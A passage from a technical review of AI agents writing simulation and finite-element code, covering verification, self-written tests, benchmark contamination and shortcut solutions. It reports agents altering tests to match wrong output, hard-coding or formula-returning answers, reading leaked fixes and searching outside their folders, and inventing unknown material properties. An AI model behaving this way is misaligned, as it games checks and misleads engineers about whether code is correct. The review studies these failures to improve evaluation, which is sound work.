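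Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had higher shares of violations than GPT-5.4, though GPT-6.1 Terra had a much lower share. Writing the specification first made little difference to GPT-5.4. However, Song and colleagues ran all the OpenAI models with reasoning set to "none", so the figures do not measure how these models perform when they reason before answering. The study also omitted GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the best performers on the FEM-Bench extension.

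A violation matters only if it changes the solution. Before generating any files, Song and colleagues picked 98 requests and the points at which they would compare solutions. Of the 294 single-pass files for these requests, 120 ran to completion and could be compared. The solution was off by more than 1% in 56 of the 63 files with a violation, but in only 6 of the 48 that satisfied every check. The median error was 0.004% for the files that satisfied every check and 193% for those with a violation, which is larger than the 100% error of a file that returned zero everywhere.

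One violating file nevertheless gave the right answer because the model had rewritten an elastic bar as an equivalent diffusion problem, which the verifier's table does not include. Two files that satisfied every check were off by about 100%. Their equations were right, but the concentration changed sharply within a layer about 0.3 mm wide, and the meshes in both the generated files and the references were too coarse to resolve it. Files that pass the equation checks therefore still need solution verification.

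Code written for other solvers can also run but be wrong. In *FEABench*, Mudur, Cui and colleagues (2025) had AI models write commands for COMSOL. They found that 88% of the commands ran with the best method, but warn that "high executability does not guarantee alignment" with the problem description. For example, COMSOL's messages would not reveal a wrong physical unit. *EasyFoam* (2026) examines 56 fluid dynamics tasks that passed numerical checks but failed an evaluation of the requested quantities. In 51 of them, at least one quantity, such as a bubble's shape or a flow rate, disagreed with a physical reference.

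### Repairing a file against a misread request

An engineer with a new problem has no expert reference file. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether the verifier could help when the only reference was the model's own interpretation of the request. Each model wrote down its interpretation, wrote an input file, and had one chance to correct the file. In one version of the experiment, the model reviewed the file itself, and in another it received the verifier's list of differences between the file and the interpretation. The score was the share of checks against the expert reference that the corrected file passed, with more weight on serious errors.

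The list gave significantly better results than self-review for two of the seven models, GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B, and significantly worse results for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna. The harm came mainly from misread requests. For example, a model might write the correct stiffness into the file but record the wrong value in its reading of the request. The verifier then reports a mismatch, and the model changes the file to match the wrong value. This pattern accounts for 28 of the 35 cases in which the list made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse, and 30 of 54 for GPT-5.4. Self-review produced it in no cases for GPT-5.4 mini and two for GPT-5.4. Running the files would not have revealed the damage, since slightly more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the list than after self-review.

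Song and colleagues then corrected the misreadings in stages and repeated the experiment. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the table shows how much higher the average was with the verifier's list than with self-review.

| Correctable misreadings fixed | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.037 | −0.018 | −0.048 |
| One third | 0.000 | +0.025 | −0.021 |
| Two thirds | +0.026 | +0.041 | −0.001 |
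| All | +0.038 | +0.047 | +0.012 |

The trend is clear, though the gains are modest. Even with every correctable misreading fixed, GPT-5.4's files averaged 0.864 after the repair, which means many still contained errors. An engineer should read and correct the specification before using it to check anything. The specification is shorter than the input file, and reading it requires no knowledge of MOOSE.

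*Agent4FreeFem* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the weak forms in a symbolic language and a "semantic reviewer" checks that they are mathematically equivalent to the specified ones. The reviewer uses both the specification and the engineer's original description, so it may catch a misread request unless it misreads the request in the same way.

### When nobody can read the equations

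The verifier compares files literally, so it flags a correct file that uses different units or a mirrored geometry. It also flags a correct file if the expert reference is wrong. Song and colleagues expect the approach to work for FEniCS and other tools where the equations are written term by term, but not to apply directly to languages where solver calls hide them. A Python solver written from scratch would also be difficult to check because its equations are spread over loops and matrix entries.

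An engineer can still test such a program on a simplified version of the real problem. *False Summit and Silent Drift* describes a newcomer who simulated graphene growth in MOOSE with help from GPT and Claude models. In the simulated furnace, flowing gas that contains methane heats up from 300 to 1273 K, and its density falls about fourfold. Both assistants left the density out of the term for methane carried along by the gas, which created a false source or sink of methane wherever the gas expanded. In one version of the model, the methane content fell to 27% of its inlet value, which looked as if the growing graphene were consuming it. Switching off the surface reaction exposes this error, because the methane content should then be the same everywhere.

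This is a test with a known answer, but it uses the engineer's own file. However, it only detects errors that affect the quantity it measures. In the same project, GPT set the inlet velocity to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s. The test for that stage measured the shape of the flow but not its speed, so the error went undetected for 13 more prompts. A hand calculation from the flow rate, pressure and tube diameter would have revealed it immediately.

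Conservation checks have the same weakness. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) asked a model to simulate underground storage of carbon dioxide, with injection at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring until day 3,650. The generated files set the injection rate to 5 or 10 kg/s and did not stop the injection. If injection continued to the last day, the total would be 6 to 12 times the requested amount. The mass-balance check still passed because the stored mass matched the mass the simulation had injected.

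In another test, they deliberately gave the sealing layer above the reservoir the permeability of the storage rock. The simulation finished and passed all its physics checks. The value was physically possible, so only a comparison with the request could show that it was in the wrong place.

### Keeping the model away from the equations

Some developers avoid the problem by not letting the model write equations. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) describes a system in which the model turns a request into a form with fixed fields for the type of problem, material, loads and supports. Ordinary code then passes the form to one of five human-written solver templates, which cover elasticity, rubber-like materials, plasticity, heated structures and fracture. The model also writes code for the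 geometry if the shape isn't in a built-in catalogue.

Upadhyay and Reinhart checked the templates on ten problems with analytical or published answers. Errors ranged from under 0.0001% for a compressed rubber block to about 5% for a metal bar stretched past its yield point. They point out that this tests "the solver templates, not the LLM". The templates keep the model from inventing a wrong weak form, but it can still choose the wrong template or fill in the wrong load.

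They tested the model's part separately, and much less thoroughly. The model produced a valid form for all 15 requests, nine at the first attempt and six after automatic feedback. "Valid" means only that the form is complete and physically possible. On the ten ordinary requests, 97.1% of the fields were correct. The system also turned all three deliberately invalid requests into valid forms instead of rejecting them, so a user might receive a correct solution to a problem they hadn't posed.

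Nine of ten attempts at unusual shapes succeeded. The automatic checks require a positive volume and correctly named surfaces but do not compare the shape with the request, so a shape with a hole in the wrong place could pass.

The system's main demonstration may contain an error of this kind. The request specifies a steel L-shaped bracket with its base fixed and a "downward shear traction" of 50 MPa on the top face of the vertical arm. This is contradictory, because a shear force on a horizontal face acts sideways. A downward load of 50 MPa would produce a compressive stress in the arm of only a fifth of the 250 MPa yield stress and shorten the arm by about 0.02 mm. Upadhyay and Reinhart instead report general yielding at about 21 MPa and a displacement of 37 mm.

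A sideways load would explain the yielding. The top face measures 20 × 10 mm and is 60 mm above the horizontal arm. Simple beam theory predicts that the vertical arm yields across its whole section when the sideways traction $t$ satisfies

$$t\times 200\ \text{mm}^2\times 60\ \text{mm}=250\ \text{MPa}\times 1000\ \text{mm}^3,$$

which gives $t=20.8$ MPa. So the system probably applied the load sideways without telling the user that the request was ambiguous. None of the ten template tests could have detected this.

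*PDE-Agents*, in which the model likewise supplies only a solver's parameters, tested its system on ten requests involving three fictional materials whose properties were available only in a database. Without access to the database, the model made up the properties, and all ten simulations still counted as successful. For one material, whose conductivity was 312 W/mK, it chose values between 0.15 and 0.35.

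Whether this affected the result depended on the problem. In a steady problem with fixed temperatures at the edges and no heat source, the conductivity cancels out of the equation, so even a value 2,000 times too small gives the right temperatures. In a time-dependent problem, the maximum temperature was wrong by 949 K. The material was fictional, so the model could not have guessed its properties and should have asked for them. When the developers gave it access to the database in a suitable way, or put the properties in the request, it used the correct values every time.

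Taverniers and colleagues measured how much human-written rules can help Claude Sonnet 4.6 write input files for two carbon dioxide storage problems, with 20 attempts per setup. With no extra help, 5 of the 20 files had a valid structure. With documentation and examples, all 20 did, but none of the simulations met all the requirements, mostly because the initial state or the well settings were wrong. When fixed rules calculated the initial state and well settings from the values in the request, all 20 simulations met the requirements. The developers wrote the rules with problems like these in mind, so the result may not hold for requests the rules do not cover.

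The main drawback of this approach is its limited range. Upadhyay and Reinhart's system cannot simulate two parts in contact, for example, and a person must write and check another template for each new type of physics. The benefit is that the model's output is short enough to review. *GranularGPT* (2026), which simulates grains and powders, likewise has the model produce a structured description that the user can inspect and change before the simulation starts.

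### Do people make the same mistake?

People also write down the wrong equations, but there is little evidence of how often. The most direct figure comes from *MooseBench*. Experts wrote its 220 reference files, and a later revision corrected 38 reaction terms in 34 of them (15%). This rate isn't comparable with the models' much higher 41–60%, because the experts were preparing reference answers for publication, the corrections all concerned one kind of term, and Song and colleagues did not ask engineers to write files under the same conditions as the models.

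People can also make mistakes in the request or in the checks. The contradictory load on the bracket was in a prompt that people had chosen for a demonstration. In the graphene project, the flow test required the speed at the centre to be twice the inlet speed. That ratio is correct for a round tube, which some early versions modelled. The later simulations used a flat two-dimensional channel, where the theoretical ratio is 1.5, so a correct simulation would have failed the test.

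## When the same model writes the code and its tests

The graphene project's flow test expected the wrong speed ratio, so a correct program would have failed it and the failure would have attracted attention. If the program had contained the same mistake, it would have passed the test. A test's expected answer therefore must not share the code's errors.

Engineers usually meet this condition by taking the expected answer from a source outside the program, such as a textbook formula or a published target. When a coding agent writes its own tests, the same model reads the request, writes the program and supplies the expected answer.

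### What the failed agents had checked

In the agent trials on the FEM-Bench extension, six models made 926 submissions, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. In all 249 cases, the agent had checked its code in some way before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues wanted to know why these checks missed the mistakes.

They read more than 20 of the failed runs themselves and, with the help of trial labelling by language models, settled on six categories of weak checking. Three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) then labelled every case independently. Each received the run record, the submitted code, the reference implementation and the benchmark results, and could assign several categories to a case. The three models chose identical labels in 104 cases. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the evidence for the other 145 and made the final decision.

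| Weakness | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few situations | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a cube, and the solver failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Generic consistency checks taken as proof | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 accepted a similar solver because its stiffness matrix was symmetric and it handled rigid movement correctly. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
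| Code and test share an error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both the program and the expected results. |
| Test altered to fit the output | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| Code changed after the last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version produced a negative accumulated plastic strain, which is impossible. |
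| Tolerance too loose | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a program that returned zero would have passed. |

The two most common weaknesses occurred together in 137 cases. The vibration solvers show why this combination is dangerous. When a program computes an element's stiffness, it multiplies each term by a factor that converts volume on a standard cube into volume on the real element. If the program gets this factor wrong on distorted elements, the stiffness matrix is still symmetric because each term was symmetric before the multiplication. Rigid movement still produces no force because it causes no strain, so the wrong factor multiplies zero. On an undistorted cube, the factor is correct. A program with this error would therefore pass every check that GLM-5.2 relied on.

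A shared error is harder to notice, because the test may look thorough. For instance, the hardening value of a metal that has yielded is easy to misread, because it can mean the slope of stress against total strain or against plastic strain alone. If the elastic stiffness is 200 GPa and the hardening value is 20 GPa, an extra total strain of 1% adds 200 MPa of stress under the first reading and 182 MPa under the second. If the program and its test both use the wrong reading, their results will match exactly.

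When a test fails, the agent must decide whether the code or the test is wrong, and tests written by models often are. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined 100 invalid model-written tests and found that 28% checked for behaviour that was not in the specification. Correcting the test is sometimes right, but in 30 of the failed submissions the agent changed the test or reinterpreted the result when it should have fixed the code.

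Changing the code after the last test is the easiest problem to prevent. Of the 15 cases, 14 came from SimpleAgent, which did not check that the agent had tested the version it submitted.

The judges knew that every program was wrong and which inputs it had failed on, so they could easily conclude that the tests should have covered those inputs. Their agreement was highest for code changed after testing (Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), followed by shared errors (0.73) and poor coverage (0.61). The analysis also left out successful submissions, whose agents may have used equally narrow tests, so the percentages don't show that these habits cause failure.

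### Tests written after the code

A language model generates each token based on the preceding text, which can include code it has just written. A mistake in that code can therefore affect the tests it writes next, even if the model interpreted the request correctly.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models. The models wrote short Python programs. For each task, the researchers kept one program that ran but gave wrong answers, choosing the one whose fault was hardest to expose. The models' tests detected 25% of these faults when written before any code, but only 14% when written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

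*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that, on average, only 2.98% of the tests models wrote from faulty code exposed the fault. Reasoning models wrote more tests confirming the faulty behaviour than other models did.

It therefore helps to have the model write the tests first, from the specification alone. But in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had selected difficult ones. Writing the tests first also doesn't help if the model has misread the specification.

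### Good coders and good testers

Hamdi and colleagues also measured how well models write tests for code they have not seen. Each model received a description of a function and the required tests, then wrote the tests in a single pass. A test succeeded only if the reference implementation passed it and all the deliberately faulty programs failed it.

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs, single-pass |
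|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, so only the rankings are comparable. Fable 5.1 ranked first of the 15 models at writing code but eighth at writing tests. Luna ranked third at writing tests, although it wrote a correct program in barely half its trials.

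A model can also do well at one of these skills and poorly at the other on the same task. Fable 5.1 solved the plate problem every time when it had the element formulas, but none of the tests it wrote for that problem succeeded. For the Specht shape functions, all of its tests succeeded, though it wrote the functions correctly in only two of five trials. Astra's tests for these functions also all succeeded, though it never wrote the functions correctly in a single pass. The shape function tests probably succeeded because these functions have to meet simple conditions at the corners of the element, which a tester can check without deriving the formulas.

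The prompts specified what each test should examine, so these scores don't measure the ability to decide what to test, which is where the failed agents were weakest.

### A tester that cannot read the code

The failed submissions led Hamdi and colleagues to try dividing the work between two agents. The coder writes the function and can run it up to three times before handing over a version. The tester has the same specification and can run the compiled program, but sees neither the source code nor the coder's conversation. It keeps its tests and reruns them on each new version. The coder receives written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can submit the program.

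In one run of this system, Fable 5.1's first program for simulating a rubber-like solid matched an exact solution but was still badly wrong. It reproduced the formula for a uniform deformation to within about $1.4\times10^{-11}$, close to rounding error. When Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes, 7 of its 15 tests failed.

One cause was a mistake in the tangent. The stiffness of rubber changes as it deforms, so the program must find the balance of forces by repeated correction. At each step it calculates the remaining imbalance, uses the tangent to predict how the forces would respond to a small movement, and moves the nodes accordingly. It stops when almost no imbalance remains. A wrong tangent changes the steps but not the position where the forces balance.

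For example, suppose stretching a spring by $u$ takes a force of $u+u^3$. The correct tangent is $1+3u^2$. If a program leaves out the $3u^2$, each correction replaces $u$ with $F-u^3$, where $F$ is the load. With $F=0.5$, the program still settles at the right answer, 0.424. With $F=2$, the right answer is 1, but the program, starting from zero, produces 2, then −6, then 218. A test with a small load would not reveal the mistake.

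After Fable corrected the tangent, four tests still failed. Astra then wrote a test that moved the whole boundary by the same amount. Everything inside should have moved with it, but an interior node ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative of a shape function and corrected it. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and then the benchmark.

The loaded bar shows one way a uniform deformation can hide a wrong derivative. The strain in an element of length $h$ is $(u_2-u_1)/h$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the displacements of its left and right ends. The weights $-1/h$ and $1/h$ are the derivatives of the shape functions. They add to zero, so moving both ends equally causes no strain. Suppose the program instead uses $-1/(2h)$ as the weight for the left end.

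In a test with one element held at the wall, $u_1$ is zero, so the wrong weight multiplies zero and the strain is correct. The force on the left end is wrong, but the wall holds that end still, so the program's displacements match the formula exactly and a test that compares only displacements passes. With two elements joined together, moving both outer ends by 1 should also move the middle node by 1, but the program moves it by 0.8. A uniform stretch of the two elements would also expose the mistake, because the middle node would move by 0.4 instead of 0.5. This is why the patch test needs nodes inside the patch that are free to move.

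With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the system reached a Pass^3 of 88.8%, the highest in the study. With the roles reversed, it reached 84.7%. In single-pass trials, Astra scored 68.8% and Fable 79.4%.

The experiment was exploratory, and the benefit of a second agent is less clear than these figures suggest. It didn't test either model as a single agent, so the improvement may have come from running code or using more tokens. Hamdi and colleagues recommend comparing one agent with two on the same computing budget. They also designed the system after studying failures on the same 17 tasks. With Fable as the coder, correct submissions rose only from 74 out of 85 in a single pass to 75 with two agents. With Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester, they rose from 70 to 79, even though Fable had the lower test-writing score.

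The tester approved 16 wrong programs out of 170. Fifteen of them were for the two tasks in which the coder had to produce the Specht formulas itself. When the prompt specified what to examine, both models had written successful tests for these shape functions every time, which suggests that the hard part was choosing the right tests.

### How independent are two authors?

A second model can expose a mistake only if it does not make the same one. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program independently and a vote decides between their outputs. Under some proposals, testers needed no known answers and accepted any output on which two programs agreed.

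*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

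Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). About half of the faults involved two or more versions. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

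The experiment covered one problem and used students. Supporters of N-version programming disputed it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing the work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs. Of 69 programs in three languages, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. The main cause was a geometry mistake that agents from different companies made in all three languages. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three points. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them has a radius of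 5.05. If one of these agents had written the tests for another's program, the expected answers in the tests would have matched the program's wrong answers.

Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 across all possible groups of three programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the gain possible with independent failures. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, where tests are most needed.

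Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what matters in choosing a second model. If two models judge whether a false claim is true, with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that each model is wrong 10% of the time. Independent models would both be wrong 1% of the time, but a correlation of 0.36 raises this to 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 3.3%, while halving one model's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 2.9%.

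The two correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families. They used simple classifiers to assess factual claims from a model's internal activity. Mixing families reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An engineer should therefore prioritize the tester's accuracy over using a different model family.

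The problem may be smaller for simulation code than these figures suggest. Two wrong verdicts on a true-or-false claim always match, but two wrong stress values can differ, which would reveal an error. Two studies, neither of which tested simulation code, also conflict on whether better models will make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' code failed in more distinctive ways.

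### Properties instead of answers

Some tests need no exact answer, so they avoid the problem of the code and its test sharing a wrong one. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. A metamorphic test runs the program on related inputs and checks that the outputs are related as they should be. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) writes such a relation as $f(g(X))=h(f(X))$, where $f$ is the program and $X$ its input. For example, if $g$ rotates a structure together with its loads and supports, $h$ rotates the displacements by the same angle.

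*Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) argues that checking a solution is often easier than producing one, so checking properties can break a "cycle of self-deception" in which a model repeats its own bias. Astra's test of moving the whole boundary supports this, since it needed no formula for rubber and found a mistake that comparison with an exact solution had missed.

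However, rigid movement was also among the checks that misled GLM-5.2. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a correct program. A violation therefore proves that the program is wrong, but many wrong programs also satisfy the relation. The table shows the results of checking four faulty versions of the bar program against three such properties and one known answer.

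| Fault | Twice the load doubles the displacement | Force at the wall equals the total load | Moving both ends equally moves every node equally | Tip moves by 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load doubled | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Same load spread evenly | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stiffness ten times too large | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Wrong derivative at each element's left end | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

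The three properties together catch two of the four faults. They miss the evenly spread load and the wrong stiffness because code with either fault correctly solves a problem about a different bar.

How useful such tests are depends on which properties the tester chooses. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, reports that researchers have used metamorphic tests on programs for differential equations, and says that listing suitable relations is a critical first step. According to *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), Vikram and colleagues found that the properties language models wrote were often wrong or trivial. A trivial property might check only that a function returns the right type of value.

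More recent results are better. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) used two such systems to test ten established programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136. However, the models were testing programs with existing documentation, not code they had just written from their own reading of a request.

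Even when an agent chooses a good property to test, the test it writes can depend on the code being checked. Checking the force at the wall requires the total load. If the agent calculates that load from the request, the expected force is 0.5, and the program with the doubled load fails because it returns 1. If the test instead gets the load from the program's own load routine, the expected force is also 1 and the faulty program passes.

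## When the answers are known in advance

When testers take the expected answer from a textbook or published benchmark, the program's mistakes cannot affect that answer. But the benchmark and its solution may have been in the model's training data, or the model may find the answer while working, for example in a nearby file. The model may also write code that produces the expected output without solving the problem. It can do this even without a published answer, because a test's data can reveal its solution.

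### Benchmarks in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code, and the classic mechanics tests are public by design. The target for LE1, 92.7 MPa, appears in COMSOL's and ESRD's documentation, on Feel++'s website and in femorph-solver's source code. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways a benchmark can enter training data, including blog posts, teaching materials, solution write-ups and copies of the benchmark's own files. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) adds papers that quote a benchmark question as an example. Textbook problems are especially exposed because courses have to print the worked answers.

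Models may also learn the answers to newer benchmarks during training. Somasekharan and colleagues took their 24 programming problems from public repositories and courses, including a 12-step course on the Navier–Stokes equations. The *PDEAgent-Bench* dataset and scripts are public, so later models may train on them.

The clearest evidence that models memorize benchmark answers comes from ordinary software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 500 tasks drawn from open-source Python projects. GPT-5 questioned each of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash once did so when given little more than the task's ID number.

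Overlap with a published program shows that a model has seen it, but not that the model needed it. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write 186 whole programs without internet access, then measured how many of each program's 12-token sequences also appeared in a public reference version. For Claude Fable 5, the overlap exceeded half in 30 tasks and reached 98% in one, but Fable succeeded slightly less often on those 30 tasks than on the rest. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 9.6 percentage points more often on its high-overlap tasks, so remembering the reference may help, but it did not guarantee a working program.

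It is fine for a model to recall a sound algorithm, since engineers also learn methods such as central differences from books. A model that correctly recalls the Specht shape functions can write a program that works for many plates, whereas recalling the answer 92.7 MPa helps with only one plate under one load.

A tester can tell recall from competence by changing the problem. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that changing a question's meaning should change the answer, while rewording it should not. A model that relies on memory may keep the old answer when the meaning changes and lose it when only the wording does. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), seven models had to predict the output of programs. Their success rates fell by 3 to 9 percentage points when the researchers rewrote the tasks but kept the logic. This suggests that recall contributed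 to the models' scores, but most of their ability survived the change.

In mechanics, the tester has to choose the change to a benchmark carefully. LE1 is a linear problem, so doubling the load doubles the stress to 185.4 MPa, and a program that had stored the original 92.7 MPa could scale it. Changing the hole would require a new solution.

### Answers found while working

In preliminary runs for the FEM-Bench extension, some agents looked for the reference implementations outside their assigned folder. Hamdi and colleagues then put OpenHands in a container that hid the local reference files but allowed internet access. The agents used browser tools in 30 of 510 runs. Some also used the command line to download material from the public FEM-Bench repository, which contained tasks from the earlier version.

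These downloads show that agents will look for related code when they can reach it. They do not prove cheating, since an engineer might also look at earlier examples, and the repository's older tasks were not the 17 the agents had to solve. The downloads probably did not raise the scores much either, because OpenHands did not clearly outperform SimpleAgent, which had no internet access.

Agents have found actual answers in software benchmarks. After its probe, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and later reported that pass rates on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge how agents had passed this and four other benchmarks in 3,810 successful runs. Many agents had read the human fix in the project's version history,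 which the benchmark had left on the computer.

For each model, Luo and colleagues measured the share of solved tasks in which at least one successful run had deliberately exploited a shortcut of this kind. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models ran under different settings, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the model. Still, on the 36 tasks that both versions of Fable solved, the share fell from 67% to 11%. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a new model will behave like the previous one.

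### Code that returns the answer without solving for it

The inputs to a test problem can reveal its solution. In the sine example, $-u''=f$ with $u=\sin(\pi x)$, the source term $f$ is $\pi^2$ times the solution, so a program can get the exact answer by dividing $f$ by $\pi^2$, without using a mesh, a matrix or a boundary condition.

A program that returns the benchmark's known answer instead of computing it has zero error on every mesh, apart from rounding. The formula for the observed order then divides zero by zero, so the order is undefined. An automatic check could easily miss this. In standard computer arithmetic, an undefined result is neither above nor below any number, so a rule that rejects orders below 1.9 would accept the program.

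A second manufactured solution exposes it. For $u=x(1-x)e^x$, the source term is $f=x(x+3)e^x$. The table compares the values at $x=0.5$.

| Program | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| Central differences, $h=1/4$ | 1.053 | 0.399 |
| Central differences, $h=1/8$ | 1.013 | 0.409 |
| $f/\pi^2$, any mesh | 1.000 | 0.292 |

The shortcut looks better than the real solver on the first problem, but on the second its answer is 29% too low no matter how fine the mesh is, so its observed order of convergence is zero. A tester who only scaled the sine load would never notice the error, because the shortcut's answer, $f/\pi^2$, is correct for every multiple of that load.

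Coding agents have written programs that return a known solution instead of computing one. Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, gave an agent based on GPT-5.2 five attempts at each of 290 problems, most with manufactured solutions. The instructions prescribed a finite-difference solver but did not forbid the agent from working out the exact solution. Of the 1,162 programs that passed, 125 (11%) returned the exact solution. Of these, 120 just evaluated a formula, and the other five ran a solver but did not return its result.

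The share varied widely between equations, with 63 of 179 passing programs for waves and none of 48 for elasticity. The solutions to the wave problems may have been easier to guess because the starting state already shows their shape.

The agent could usually have solved these problems without the shortcut. When Linghu and Wang repeated the experiment with a prompt that prohibited it, 107 of the 125 runs passed with a numerical solver. The overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 percentage points, while the share of runs that passed by solving the equation rose by 6.9 points. They kept the prohibition in later experiments, which included agents based on Claude and DeepSeek models, and found no shortcut among the 7,845 programs that passed in those experiments.

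So a clear instruction is an easy and effective remedy, at least for these agents, though it works only if the agent obeys it. The prompt also warned that a check would reject the near-zero errors a formula produces, which may have helped.

It would be harsh to call all 125 programs failures, because someone who needs the answer to one problem may prefer an exact formula to an approximation. But it would be a mistake to treat a pass as evidence that the program can solve the equation, and then run it with a different load.

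Knowing the answer can also change which equation a genuine solver solves. In one of Linghu and Wang's tasks, the displayed source term had the wrong sign. Programs written without the exact solution solved the equation as stated and failed, because the expected answer had the opposite sign. When the prompt included the exact solution, the programs solved the equation that this solution satisfies, and passed. In this case the agent worked around a mistake in the task, but an engineer who deliberately changes a textbook problem could get code that solves the original version instead.

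Some tests of simulation agents make this possible by putting the exact solution in the prompt, as *MOOSEnger* does. *AutoPDE* (2026) describes the same practice for its manufactured-solution cases. *PDEAgent-Bench* withholds the exact solution, but a program that recovered it from the source term would do well on all three of the benchmark's checks.

### What makes special-casing more likely

Research on ordinary programming suggests that faulty tests encourage agents to hard-code answers to particular test cases. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 difficult programming problems with most of the tests in a readable file. On the 145 clear problems, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI never. The other nine problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the stated rules. Codex hard-coded answers in four of these,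 Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two.

Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, and the models date from 2025. But the pattern matters for mechanics because published targets are sometimes wrong or inexact. For example, an agent told to closely match the theoretical displacement of MacNeal and Harder's curved roof may have no honest way to do so. It should report the conflict, and its instructions should explicitly allow this.

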